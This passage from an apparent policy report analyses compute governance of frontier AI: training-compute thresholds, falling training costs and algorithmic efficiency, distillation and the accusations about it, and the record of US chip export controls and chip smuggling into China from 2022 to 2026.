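This is just under 10²⁵ FLOP, the threshold in the European Union's AI Act. At 50 percent utilisation, the same run would exceed it. Epoch AI lists the A100 at about $12,000, so buying the chips alone would cost about $120 million, although a developer could rent them for the three months instead.

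Under the EU law, regulators presume that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses "systemic risk". Its developer must notify the European Commission, test the model, assess and reduce its risks, secure it and report serious incidents. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 set a threshold ten times higher, at 10²⁶. American developers had to tell the government about training runs above that level, share the results of safety tests and report how they protected the model's weights. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, the threshold was 10²³. The order also required owners to report computing clusters capable of more than 10²⁰ operations a second, enough to do 10²⁶ FLOP in under 12 days at full speed. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but the EU rule is still in force.

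A compute threshold is practical because a developer can estimate a model's compute before training begins, when there is no model to test, and a cloud company can check the figure without learning how the model works. Small firms also rarely reach the threshold. Heim and Koessler nonetheless recommend the threshold only as a first filter, and would use tests of what the model can do to decide which safeguards it needs. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) and *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) reach much the same conclusion. The California report notes that training compute is a weak guide to risk because it doesn't reflect how developers distribute a model or how people use it.

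A fixed threshold also covers more models every year. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) gives a median forecast of 165 models above 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2028, and 81 above 10²⁶. At the end of 2025 OpenAI had the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s, each capable of about 10¹⁵ operations a second. A training run using all of them at 40 percent utilisation would have reached 10²⁶ FLOP in about 40 hours.

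Regulators could raise the threshold to keep the number of models manageable. But as training becomes more efficient, models below the threshold can do what once required a model above it, which is a reason to lower the threshold.

### How frontier AI compares with the earlier technologies

Frontier AI costs far more to develop than any earlier technology that escaped control, but the finished weights can be copied as cheaply as a song.

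| Technology | Entry cost | Copying cost | Detectability | Suppliers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cryptography | A computer and a free program | Almost nothing | Low: people can post or print the code anywhere | Hundreds, though a few large firms write the most popular software |
| File sharing | A home computer and an internet connection | Almost nothing | Medium: other users can see a sharer's internet address | One company ran Napster; later networks needed none |
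| Consumer drones | About $200 | The price of another drone | Medium: people can see the drone, but its pilot is harder to find | One dominant maker, DJI, and mostly Chinese parts |
| CRISPR kits | About $160 | Little, since the bacteria multiply by themselves | Low: the work happens indoors | A few kit sellers and many laboratory suppliers |
| Frontier AI: training | Tens of millions of dollars in 2024 | Nearly the full cost of another run | High for the largest sites | One maker of EUV machines, one main chip manufacturer, three memory makers |
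| Frontier AI: finished weights | A few dozen chips to run a large model | Almost nothing | Low | One developer while the model is closed; anyone with a copy after that |

Someone who obtains a model's weights gets a bigger head start than A. Q. Khan's customers got from the centrifuge designs and parts they bought. Those customers still had to get an enrichment plant working, while someone with the weights already has a trained model. A chokepoint in the chip supply can therefore keep people from building a model but does much less to stop them from using a copy.

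Running a model costs less than training it but more than copying it. Sastry and colleagues estimate that one copy of a large model needs perhaps a few dozen chips. Forty H100s would cost about $1 million at the $25,000 each that Epoch AI lists, and would draw about 50 kilowatts, one five-hundredth as much as the 20,000-chip cluster. That is too much for most hobbyists, but a company or a well-funded criminal group could afford it and keep the machines in an ordinary server room. A service for millions of users needs thousands of chips in large data centres, so an authority could find it far more easily than a private copy.

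For this reason, Sastry and colleagues argue that rules on the use of AI are not enough to prevent the worst dangers. Regulators could not find every copy of a leaked model, and even a single user could cause widespread harm, for instance by getting a model to design a new pathogen and sharing the design. Sastry and colleagues therefore want governments to oversee training as well, while there are still few developers to watch.

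### Warnings and objections

Sastry and colleagues described several ways governments could regulate computing power. Cloud companies could report very large rentals, an international registry could track AI chips, and technical limits built into chips could prevent a risky training run unless several parties agreed to it. Some of these ideas still needed basic research, and the authors disagreed about which were desirable.

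Sastry and colleagues also warned that compute governance could itself cause harm. A cloud company that has to tell AI work from other work must look into what its customers are doing, which threatens their privacy. Its reports to the government would contain commercial and strategic secrets that spies would want. Whoever decides who gets compute could also gain a great deal of power over the economy and politics. They therefore proposed leaving small-scale computing alone, using compute controls only for risks that justify acting in advance, and regularly reviewing the list of controlled technologies.

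Critics including Adam Thierer and Jeremy Howard thought that licences for large training runs could protect established companies from competition and give them influence over their regulators. This concern is fair, since OpenAI staff helped write the report. It applies less to a reporting duty that starts at 10²⁶ FLOP, which falls mainly on the largest companies and leaves small ones alone.

Paul Scharre, an analyst of military technology, raised a separate objection to export controls on chips. He worried that the United States had acted too early and should have kept China dependent on chips from democratic countries. Gregory Allen, another analyst, replied that China had been working toward independence long before the American controls of October 2022. Sastry and colleagues also expected the controls to encourage evasion, including smuggling.

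The AI researcher Sara Hooker argued in 2024 that the link between compute and risk is too unstable to justify rules based on FLOP thresholds. Heim and Koessler replied that she had misjudged how the laws use thresholds, since crossing one mostly leads to reporting and testing. They added that training methods improve gradually, so regulators have time to adjust.

Their reply is less convincing about compute that developers use outside the main training run. Later improvements, such as fine-tuning (further training on a smaller set of data), usually take about 1 percent as much compute as the main run, but can improve a model as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute would. A model trained with 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP could therefore stay below the European threshold and perform like one trained with 4 × 10²⁵. The EU law tries to count this later training, but Heim and Koessler would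 leave it out because other companies often do it, many times on the same model.

Developers can also use more compute when the model answers, by having it reason for longer or try a problem many times. Ansari (2026) explains in *Beyond Training* that a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP might then handle a task that would otherwise need one trained with 10²⁶. None of the threshold rules Ansari reviewed covers this compute. A rule that did would be harder to enforce, because a cloud company has only a few customers who rent thousands of chips for months but receives an enormous number of short requests to run models.

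Kembery (2024), in *Towards Responsibly Governing AI Proliferation*, went further and questioned whether powerful AI would keep depending on huge, visible computers. Developers might learn to train capable models with far less compute, or spread the work over many sites too small for satellites to identify. They might also publish model weights that others could then improve cheaply. Sastry and colleagues had listed several of the same risks. Kembery drew a comparison with the atomic bomb, citing the physicist Emilio Segrè's remark that the wartime plans to build one would have failed if a few nuclear measurements had been different by a factor of two. Control through compute likewise depends on how much computing a dangerous model needs, which no government can set.

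## The falling cost of matching an AI model, 2023 to 2026

Matching a given AI model gets cheaper every year. In 2017 it cost more than $1,000 to train a program to sort the photographs in ImageNet, a standard test set, with 93 percent accuracy, and in 2021 it cost $5. OpenAI spent at least $4.6 million on computing to train GPT-3 in 2020, and two years later the company Mosaic claimed to have matched it for a tenth of the price. Pilz, Heim and Brown used these examples in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) to ask who gains when training gets cheaper.

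The cost falls for three reasons. Newer chips do more arithmetic per dollar. Better training methods and data reduce the arithmetic needed to reach the same ability. A latecomer can also train on the output of a stronger model, which the first developer could not do.

### Cheaper chips

From 2023 to 2025, the average dollar spent on AI chips bought about 49 percent more performance each year, after inflation, according to Epoch AI's *Chip performance per dollar*. At that rate, performance per dollar doubles every 1.7 years. For each of 12 quarters, Epoch AI divided the combined performance of all units sold, across 24 kinds of chip, by what buyers paid for them, then fitted a trend to the results. The true rate is probably between 36 and 66 percent a year.

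AI chips' performance per dollar rose 6 percent a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled annually as Nvidia's Blackwell generation took over the market. The calculation uses the makers' specifications, which are higher than the performance chips reach on real workloads. It also prices Google's and Amazon's chips at what those companies pay their suppliers, which is probably less than an outside buyer would pay.

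Most of the gain in performance per dollar comes from chips that are much more powerful but also more expensive. Nvidia's GB300 costs about 5.5 times as much as the P100 did in 2016 but does roughly 200 times as much arithmetic, or about 37 times as much per dollar. Buyers who cannot get the newest chips miss much of this gain. The H20, which Nvidia made for China to comply with American export limits, gave about a third as much performance per dollar as the H100.

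### Measuring algorithmic efficiency

Algorithmic efficiency is how little compute a training method needs to reach a given level of performance. The most widely used estimate comes from a 2024 study led by Anson Ho of Epoch AI, which covered 231 language models released from 2012 to 2023. It found that the compute needed for a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months, which means it fell nearly threefold each year. The study looked only at pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from text, and left out post-training, the later stage that teaches the model to follow instructions and reason through problems.

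The simplest way to measure the rate is to choose a test score, find each model that reached it with less compute than any before, and draw a line through those models. If the first model used 10²⁵ FLOP and another reached the same score a year later with 10²⁴, the compute needed fell tenfold. Aaron Scher did this for models released from 2023 to 2025 in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), using scores from an index that averages ten benchmarks (standard tests for AI models). Across the lines for different scores, the median fall was 16-fold a year and a weighted average was about 60-fold.

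Each of Scher's lines was based on at most eight models, and the slopes ranged from about twofold to almost 30,000-fold a year. One critic argued that the result depended on Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, whose developers were thought to have made up for inefficient methods with extra compute. When Scher removed both, the average fell to 44-fold but the median stayed at 16-fold. A harder objection to answer is that developers increasingly train their models to do well on popular benchmarks, so a cheap new model may match an old one's score without matching its general ability.

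Few models take all the same tests, which makes it hard to compare models of different ages. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put 179 models and 38 benchmarks on one scale. They gave each model *m* a capability C and each benchmark *b* a difficulty D, and assumed that

score(m, b) = σ(α_b × (C_m − D_b))

where σ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 100 percent and α_b is how sharply the score on that benchmark rises with ability. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50 percent. A computer then chose the values that best fitted 1,324 actual scores. With every model on one scale, the researchers could compare the compute of models of similar ability, even if they had never taken the same test. Their main method gave a sixfold fall each year, and two alternatives gave ten- and twentyfold.

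In February 2026, Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* reviewed these studies and gave a rough guess of tenfold a year, including post-training.

| Estimate | What it covers | Yearly fall in compute needed | Stated range |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 2024 study | Pre-training, 2012 to 2023 | 3-fold | 1.5- to 64-fold |
| Ho and colleagues | Mostly pre-training | 6-fold | 2- to 50-fold |
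| Scher | 2023 to 2025, with some post-training | 16- to 60-fold; own forecast 20-fold | 2- to 200-fold |
| Epoch AI | All training | 10-fold | 2- to 50-fold |

The ranges are wide mainly because leading companies no longer publish how much compute they use. A small error in one model's figure can also change a slope greatly. For example, GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed about as well and used around a fifth of the compute. Continuing at that pace for a year would cut the compute needed by an implausible factor of 5¹², or about 244 million.

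The difference between a threefold and a tenfold annual fall in the compute needed to match a model matters to anyone who wants to control AI through compute. Suppose a model needs 10²⁵ FLOP today, the level at which the European Union's rules take effect. After five years of threefold falls, matching it would take about 4 × 10²² FLOP, or roughly four years on a single A100 chip at full speed. After five years of tenfold falls, the same chip could do it in under four days. The tenfold rate may not last five years, but even a threefold rate makes a fixed threshold out of date within a few years.

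*The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, cites earlier studies that estimate the cost falls 3- to 60-fold a year. If this continued unchecked, governments would eventually be unable to control AI through compute, for example once a single consumer graphics chip could train a catastrophically dangerous model. Well before then, developers could use the small, hard-to-find sites that Kembery warned about.

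### Gains that depend on scale

Much of the measured progress behind these rates has come from a few changes that help most in very large training runs and are less useful to hobbyists.

One algorithmic advance was the switch from an older design, the LSTM, to the transformer, which nearly all large language models now use. When researchers trained both at small scale, the transformer needed 6.3 times less compute at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times less at 3 × 10¹⁶. If that trend continued to 10²³ FLOP, the transformer would need more than 20,000 times less compute, but this is a long extrapolation because the experiments stopped far short of that scale. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes most of the progress between 2017 and 2023 to the transformer and to a better balance between a model's size and the amount of text it learns from.

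Smaller studies have found similar results. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) attributes 2,700-fold of a 6,930-fold gain between 2012 and 2023 to changes that depend on scale, which leaves only about 2.6-fold from changes that help at any scale. In *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, Josephson (2025) reports tests on a cut-down copy of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, in which three well-known improvements that work at any scale together saved about 3.5-fold.

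Better data probably explains much of the rest. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from late 2024, came out almost six years apart, so a tenfold efficiency gain each year would make DeepSeek-V3 about a million times more efficient. Their designs do not look different enough to explain that. But developers have also moved from raw web pages to carefully filtered text, much of it written by other models. Counts of training compute usually cover only the finished model and leave out the larger model that wrote its data, so gains from learning from a stronger model look like gains from better algorithms.

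Companies also keep some methods secret. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) finds that developers differ by up to 61-fold in the compute they need to reach the same ability. It also finds that, at the frontier, growth in compute has mattered far more than better methods. The private methods mostly help a company reach a given ability with a smaller, cheaper model.

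### The access effect and the performance effect

Pilz and colleagues treat cheaper training as a change in the relationship between money and performance. An investment *i* buys an amount of compute, which depends on chip prices. That compute yields a level of performance, which depends on algorithms. If *f* combines the two steps, then performance is *p* = *f*(*i*), and *f* rises every year. This has two effects:

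- The access effect is that a given level of performance takes less money, so more developers can reach it.
- The performance effect is that a given amount of money buys more performance, so everyone who keeps spending gets a better model, including the richest.

They imagine a large company, a medium-sized firm and an individual, none of whom can yet reach an ability X. As efficiency improves, the large company gets X first, then the firm, then the individual. By the time the individual has X, the company has gone far beyond X.

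To put numbers on this, suppose that a certain ability costs C₀ = $100 million to train today and that the cost falls threefold a year, so that after *t* years it is

C(t) = C₀ / 3ᵗ

If the cost falls threefold a year, a developer with $10 million can afford to match the model after about 2.1 years, and one with $1 million after about 4.2 years. Threefold is a cautious figure. If chips improve by 49 percent a year and algorithms threefold, the cost falls about 4.5-fold a year, and the $1 million developer waits about 3.1 years. If algorithms instead improve tenfold a year, as Epoch AI guesses, that wait is about 1.7 years.

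A leader who spends $100 million every year can always buy 100 times as much training as that developer, however fast costs fall. After *t* years each dollar buys 3ᵗ times as much training as it did at the start, so the leader can buy training worth 100 × 3ᵗ and the small developer 1 × 3ᵗ, both in millions of today's dollars. The 3ᵗ cancels, so the ratio changes only if their budgets change. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) reports that the cost of training frontier models rises 3.5-fold a year, so the last two columns assume that the leader's budget grows at that rate while the small developer still spends $1 million.

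| Year | Cost of the original ability | Leader-to-small ratio, both budgets fixed | Leader's growing budget | Leader-to-small ratio, leader's budget growing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $100 million | 100 to 1 | $100 million | 100 to 1 |
| 1 | $33 million | 100 to 1 | $350 million | 350 to 1 |
| 2 | $11 million | 100 to 1 | $1.2 billion | 1,200 to 1 |
| 3 | $3.7 million | 100 to 1 | $4.3 billion | 4,300 to 1 |
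| 4 | $1.2 million | 100 to 1 | $15 billion | 15,000 to 1 |
| 5 | $0.4 million | 100 to 1 | $53 billion | 53,000 to 1 |

In the fifth year the small developer can easily afford what cost $100 million at the start, but it is much further behind the leader than before. Both facts matter to a regulator. Only a few companies have the ability in the first row of the table, but by the last row thousands of organisations could afford to train a model that has it.

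The example assumes that efficiency gains reach everyone equally, that each developer has only the models it trains, and that more compute always helps. Pilz and colleagues relax each assumption. Leading companies have stopped publishing many of their methods, which widens their lead. Other developers can gain a model's abilities at once if its weights are released or stolen. Performance on some tasks also has a ceiling. Programs have read handwritten digits with more than 99 percent accuracy since the early 2000s, so a developer with more compute gains almost nothing there and the others catch up.

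Pilz and colleagues expect most dangerous abilities to appear first in the largest developers' models, which would give governments and companies time to prepare before others can reproduce them. They note exceptions, such as specialised biological tools, which could become dangerous without needing a large computer. AlphaFold, a model that predicts the shapes of proteins, took only about 10²⁰ FLOP to train.

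### What DeepSeek spent

DeepSeek, a Chinese company, brought these ideas to public attention in January 2025. Its reasoning model R1, which works through a problem at length before answering, came close to OpenAI's o1 on some benchmarks months after o1's release. R1 was built on V3, whose final training run took 2.79 million hours of chip time on Nvidia H800s. V3 performed as well as or better than Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, whose final run, according to Josephson, took 30.84 million hours on the more powerful H100.

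DeepSeek valued the chip time for V3's final training run at $2 per chip-hour, or about $5.6 million in total. That figure excluded earlier research and experiments, as DeepSeek's report stated, and the cost of buying the chips, but many people took it for the full cost of the model. DeepSeek later said that the extra training that turned V3 into R1 cost about $294,000, which excludes the cost of developing V3.

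Some of the saving came from a design called mixture of experts. V3 has 671 billion weights but uses only about 37 billion of them for each word or word fragment it produces. DeepSeek also did the arithmetic with fewer digits and found a way to store less information while processing text.

Epoch AI called the achievement impressive but in line with a long trend. Yet V3 needed only about a tenth of the compute of Llama 3.1, which came out five months earlier. Over five months, a threefold yearly trend would cut the compute needed by a factor of about 1.6, and a tenfold yearly trend by about 2.6. Part of the difference may be because Llama 3.1 was an inefficient model to compare it with.

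### Labs with a tenth of the compute

Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (April 2026) examines whether a lab with a tenth of its rivals' compute can keep up. Many Chinese and open-weight developers are in this position. In 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. The article estimates R1's compute at 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, compared with a speculative 4 × 10²⁵ for o1.

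A lab with less compute could invent better methods than its richer rivals. DeepSeek has invented several, and scarcity pushes a lab to take risks on ideas that save compute. But AI companies use most of their compute for experiments, so a richer lab can test more ideas, and test them at the larger scales where some of the best ones start to work. Richer labs also pay more, with junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earning around twice as much as those at DeepSeek after adjusting for the cost of living.

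A lab could also copy its rivals' methods. A small academic team came fairly close to matching AlphaFold 2 within seven months of its release, although DeepMind had published little about it. Several labs built reasoning models within months of o1's release. But rich labs can also copy methods from the papers that poorer labs publish. Even a lab that learned a rival's method on the day of release would need perhaps three months to train its own model, and the rival would keep improving in the meantime.

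The third option is to train on the rivals' output. Epoch AI thinks this explains more of how these labs keep up than the other two options do.

### Distillation

Distillation means training a model, the student, on the outputs of a stronger one, the teacher. In the original method, the student learns from the teacher's probabilities for every possible next word. If a sentence begins "She poured the milk into the", a teacher might give "glass" 50 percent, "bowl" 20 percent and "car" almost nothing. The student learns more from these probabilities than from a single correct word. Companies that sell access to a closed model usually reveal few or none of them. A rival can still train on the model's answers, and people now call this distillation too.

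DistilBERT, an early example of distillation, kept 97 percent of its teacher's ability with 40 percent fewer weights and 3 percent of the training compute. In 2023 researchers at Stanford and elsewhere built Alpaca, Vicuna and WizardLM, small chat models trained on the answers of stronger closed models.

DeepSeek distilled R1 into several sizes of Qwen2.5, a family of open-weight models from the Chinese company Alibaba. It used about 800,000 examples, or roughly 4 billion tokens (words or word fragments). The table gives the percentage of questions each model answered correctly. AIME and MATH are sets of competition mathematics problems, and GPQA has graduate-level science questions with four possible answers, so random guessing would average 25 percent.

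| Model | Weights in use at once | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8 | 97.3 | 71.5 |
| Student, 32B | 32 billion | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 |
| Student, 14B | 14 billion | 69.7 | 93.9 | 59.1 |
| Student, 7B | 7 billion | 55.5 | 92.8 | 49.1 |
| Student, 1.5B | 1.5 billion | 28.9 | 83.9 | 33.8 |

The 7-billion-weight student keeps about 95 percent of R1's score on MATH but only about 69 percent on GPQA, where the smallest student does little better than guessing. A person choosing a model for school mathematics would hardly notice the difference in size, but a chemist would. Distillation cut the pre-training compute needed by a factor of hundreds or more if judged by MATH alone, but only several-fold if judged by GPQA.

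These students were already finished language models, which Alibaba had paid to train. Their general knowledge came from that training, and distillation added R1's way of reasoning. The $1 million developer in the earlier example could also start from a finished model by downloading an open-weight one, which is usually less than a year behind the best closed models.

Epoch AI thinks distillation reduces the resources needed to match a model on a broad range of tasks several-fold. One piece of evidence is Olmo 3, an open model that beat others of its size on several benchmarks after training on about a sixth as many tokens. Distillation was only part of its method, so it accounts for at most that much of a saving. OpenAI's small "mini" models suggest a similar saving. They probably have several times fewer weights than the models they learned from, yet people comparing answers preferred GPT-5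 to GPT-5-mini only about 56 percent of the time. The mini models often do worse on questions that depend on remembering facts.

Epoch AI concludes that distillation makes a tenfold gap in compute several times smaller but probably does not close it. If distillation saves a factor of four, a lab with a tenth of the compute is still behind by a factor of 2.5. Learning to reason across many kinds of task also seems to need large-scale practice by trial and error, for which a lab needs its own compute. The evidence is thin, as Epoch AI admits, and a breakthrough as large as reasoning models could change this conclusion.

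Distillation also requires access to the teacher. If a developer keeps its best model for its own use or for selected customers, nobody else can distill it. The student can copy only what the teacher already does, so distillation lowers the cost of existing abilities but does little to produce new ones.

### Anthropic's accusations

In February 2026, in a post titled *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of training models on the answers of its model Claude. MiniMax allegedly had at least 10 million exchanges with Claude. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert suggested a figure of about 10,000 tokens per exchange. That would make 100 billion tokens, or 25 times what DeepSeek used to distil R1. Lambert thought this much data could meaningfully improve a model's post-training.

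Outsiders cannot easily check the number, because Anthropic holds the records. Even if it is right, it does not show how much of MiniMax's progress came from Claude and how much from its own work. Some analysts instead compare the words and phrases that different models use unusually often. One such comparison suggests that DeepSeek switched from training on OpenAI's output to training on output from Google's Gemini. Epoch AI was unsure how much weight to give this kind of evidence, and it had also heard suggestions that Anthropic trained its models on DeepSeek's data.

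Providers forbid distillation in their terms of service, but the rule is hard to enforce. According to *DistillGuard* (2026), a study of possible defences, a provider cannot tell a query meant for distillation from an ordinary one. A student who needs help with physics and a company collecting training data may type the same question. A provider can make its answers less useful for training, but this may also make them less useful to paying customers, just as copy protection made software worse for the people who bought it.

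### Whether the meek inherit the earth

Three researchers at MIT have argued that even a developer with a tiny, fixed budget will almost catch up in the end. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, start from a scaling law for a language model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text:

L(C) = 1070 × C^(−0.155) + 1.7

Here C is the training compute in FLOP, and 1.7 is the loss that would remain however much compute a developer used. Each tenfold increase in compute removes about 30 percent of the loss above 1.7, so each increase reduces the loss by less than the one before.

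Gundlach and colleagues compare two developers who both start with $1,000, enough for about 10²⁰ FLOP. Chips improve 1.4-fold a year and algorithms 2.8-fold, which helps both equally. The small developer never spends more, so its effective compute grows about 3.9-fold a year. The leader also raises its spending about 3.6-fold a year, so its effective compute grows 14-fold. After *t* years, the gap in loss between them is

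1070 × [(3.9ᵗ × 10²⁰)^(−0.155) − (14ᵗ × 10²⁰)^(−0.155)]

The difference in loss between the leader and the small developer is zero at the start, peaks at about 0.20 after a little over three years, and shrinks to about 0.09 after ten. By then the leader is spending about $340 million and the small developer still $1,000. The gap shrinks even though the ratio of their compute keeps growing, as in the earlier cost example.

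The timing of the peak is uncertain. With an older version of the scaling law, it comes after about ten years instead of three. Gundlach and colleagues also found little data to test the idea. When they compared models by running cost, the cheap ones were catching up with the best, but when they compared them by size, as a rough stand-in for training compute, the gap looked constant or growing.

They acknowledged a more basic limit themselves. The law describes how well a model predicts human text, and those predictions can get only so close to perfect. Developers now also train models by trial and error and on data produced by other models, and the law may not apply to skills learned this way. A small advantage in skill can also be enough to win every game in a contest.

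The opposing view is that matching last year's models gets cheaper while building frontier models gets more expensive. Training compute for frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, mostly because the leading companies keep spending more, and most other companies can't afford to keep up. Anthropic's compute and infrastructure cost almost $10 billion from July to September 2026. In all of 2023, they cost $433 million, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*.

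Greater efficiency is also a reason to spend more. After R1's release, Epoch AI pointed out that larger training runs become more worthwhile when a better method gets more out of each chip. DeepSeek had published methods that should work at very large scale, so its richer rivals could use them. Spending on AI chips rose throughout the years when algorithms improved fastest. Spending could level off, as it did for ordinary computers after 2000, but only if better models stop being worth much more to customers than older ones.

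*Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026), written a year after the first paper by the same three researchers and two colleagues, accepts part of this objection. It argues that whether the gap closes depends on how one measures ability. On any measure with a maximum, such as a test score that cannot exceed 100 percent, the gap must eventually close, because both developers approach the same limit. On a measure without a maximum, it closes only if performance grows extremely slowly with compute, more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of compute.

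The gap between two models can look small or large depending on how it is measured. Suppose a task takes many steps, and one mistake ruins it. A small developer's model gets each step wrong 1 percent of the time, and the leader's 0.1 percent. The small developer's model has an even chance of finishing a task of about 69 steps, and the leader's a task of about 690. If both models become ten times more reliable, the gap in success per step shrinks from 0.9 to 0.09 percentage points, but the small developer's model now has an even chance of finishing a task of about 690 steps, and the leader's a task of about 6,900.

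Fogelson and colleagues describe two software engineers. One checks a coding model's work every few hours and wants fewer mistakes between checks, so a cheap model will eventually be almost as good for that engineer. The other wants to hand over longer and longer jobs and will keep paying for the leading model. In chess, better computers still beat weaker ones, but a cheap phone can beat the world champion, which is already good enough for most people.

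The value of restricting compute therefore depends on the danger. Where an ability has a maximum, limiting a rival's compute only delays the rival, as long as its chips and algorithms keep improving at all. The delay may be long, because on most measures of such abilities the leader pulls further ahead before the rival catches up. Some harms require only a fixed level of skill, such as enough to guide a novice through the key steps of making a biological weapon. Once a model can do that reliably, it hardly matters that the leader's model is better, and many developers with modest budgets will eventually reach the same level.

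Other harms have no obvious maximum, such as the number of computer systems an attacker can break into or how quickly an attack adapts to defences. In those cases the developer with more compute keeps an advantage and can use it for defence. Pilz and colleagues suggest that leading companies could find and fix weaknesses in software before weaker models can exploit them. They are less hopeful about biology, where even a much better model may not find a cure for something a weaker one helped to design.

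## How the controls on AI chips have held, 2022 to 2026

Since 2022 the United States has tried to keep the most advanced AI chips out of China. This is the main test of controlling AI through access to compute, because the US government had influence over most of the chip supply chain and was willing to use it. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export control agency, had earlier restricted exports of chipmaking machines and sales to particular companies such as Huawei. On 7 October 2022 it began requiring a licence to send China any chip above certain performance limits.

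### Four years of changing rules

| Date | US action | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Requires licences for advanced chips going to China | Nvidia sells China two slower chips, the A800 and H800 |
| October 2023 | Bans both, and requires licences for Chinese-owned firms anywhere | Nvidia sells China the much slower H20 |
| January 2025 | Issues the "diffusion rule", a worldwide licensing system | BIS announces in May that it will not enforce it |
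| April 2025 | Requires a licence for the H20 | Washington relents in July, then China restricts H20 imports itself |
| December 2025 and January 2026 | Allows sales of the faster H200, case by case | About 40,000 reach China |
| November 2026 | Requires licences for large-scale renting to Chinese firms, and for chips going to five more countries | Suppliers reportedly halt shipments to Southeast Asia |

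Because BIS defined the limits by performance, Nvidia could design chips that stayed just inside them. In October 2023 BIS changed the limits and made exporters report sales of chips slightly below them, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More products and countries added to export restrictions on advanced chips*. Nvidia then designed the H20 to fit the new limits. Before the April 2025 ban, China imported almost $18 billion worth of H20s, with the combined computing power of about 220,000 H100s.

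The diffusion rule would have required exporters to get licences for most of the world, on terms that varied by country, and it also covered some model weights. Industry and allied governments protested, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). BIS did not formally withdraw the rule until November 2026, so for eighteen months companies could not be sure what still applied. In May 2026 BIS had to remind exporters that they still needed a licence to supply Chinese-owned firms abroad, as Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* explains.

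The estimate of 40,000 H200s comes from *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald, 2026). Nvidia has since stopped selling them to China, and congressional leaders have agreed to use the annual defence bill to ban sales of its newer Blackwell chips there for at least 18 months, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). Congress had not passed the bill as of 4 December.

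### Estimates of smuggling

CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers took about 140,000 chips into China in 2024, but the number could have been from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. It found 132 listings for banned chips on three Chinese online marketplaces. Among listings that gave the seller's stock, those for complete servers averaged about 1,200 chips and those for loose cards about 400. That implied a total of around 100,000 H100s, although CNAS called the data patchy and probably unreliable.

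Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a larger estimate of 660,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, with a 90 percent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. An H100-equivalent is the computing power of one H100, so a newer chip counts as more than one. Epoch AI estimated the total in two ways. The first method added up the chips that prosecutors and journalists said had gone missing on the way to customers outside China, then allowed for false allegations and undetected cases, and gave about 530,000. The second multiplied the number of dealers in China by the volume each handled, and gave about 700,000.

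The missing chips came to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents, and the estimate of total smuggling depends heavily on what fraction is detected. If 200,000 of them reached China, the total would be 250,000 at a detection rate of 80 percent and 2 million at 10 percent. Epoch AI chose a middle value of 25 percent, partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud, because nobody knows the rate for chips.

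The analysis group ChinaTalk put the total for 2024 and 2025 at 452,000, close to Epoch AI's figure. But ChinaTalk started from the CNAS estimate, and Epoch AI borrowed part of the CNAS method, so their agreement is weaker support than agreement between independent estimates would be.

Trade records are more independent evidence. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. Such records never match perfectly, and some of the servers may have held ordinary processors. But Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026), in *No Red Flags*, found that servers from Malaysia and Indonesia averaged $350,000 to $450,000 each, which suggests they contained AI chips. They estimate that the restricted Nvidia chips that have reached China need more than 1.5 gigawatts of power,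 as much as over a million H100s. They are commercial analysts, and some of their data is private.

On 3 December 2026 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate that "computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). He had previously insisted that there was no evidence of smuggling.

### Two large cases

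Two cases account for about nine-tenths of the missing chips that Epoch AI counted. In one of them, American prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro in March 2026 and accused people at the company of diverting $2.5 billion of Nvidia servers through a front company. In the indictment, prosecutors explicitly place only $510 million worth in China, though they believe that most of the servers went there. A little-known Bangkok firm reportedly received the servers. Grunewald points out that they would have needed over 100 megawatts of data centre capacity, and all of Thailand has only a few hundred.

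The other case is Megaspeed, a Singapore company that imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips by November 2025. Nvidia audited the company at the US government's request and could not find about 50,000 of the chips. Nvidia later said it had found substantially all of them in other warehouses, and Megaspeed denies smuggling. If none of Megaspeed's chips went to China, a possibility that Epoch AI's model allows for, the total for the known cases falls from about 280,000 H100-equivalents to about 170,000.

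Smaller cases include those of Aperia, a Singapore cloud company whose chief executive has pleaded not guilty to smuggling charges, and a college student who carried six chips.

### Renting chips abroad

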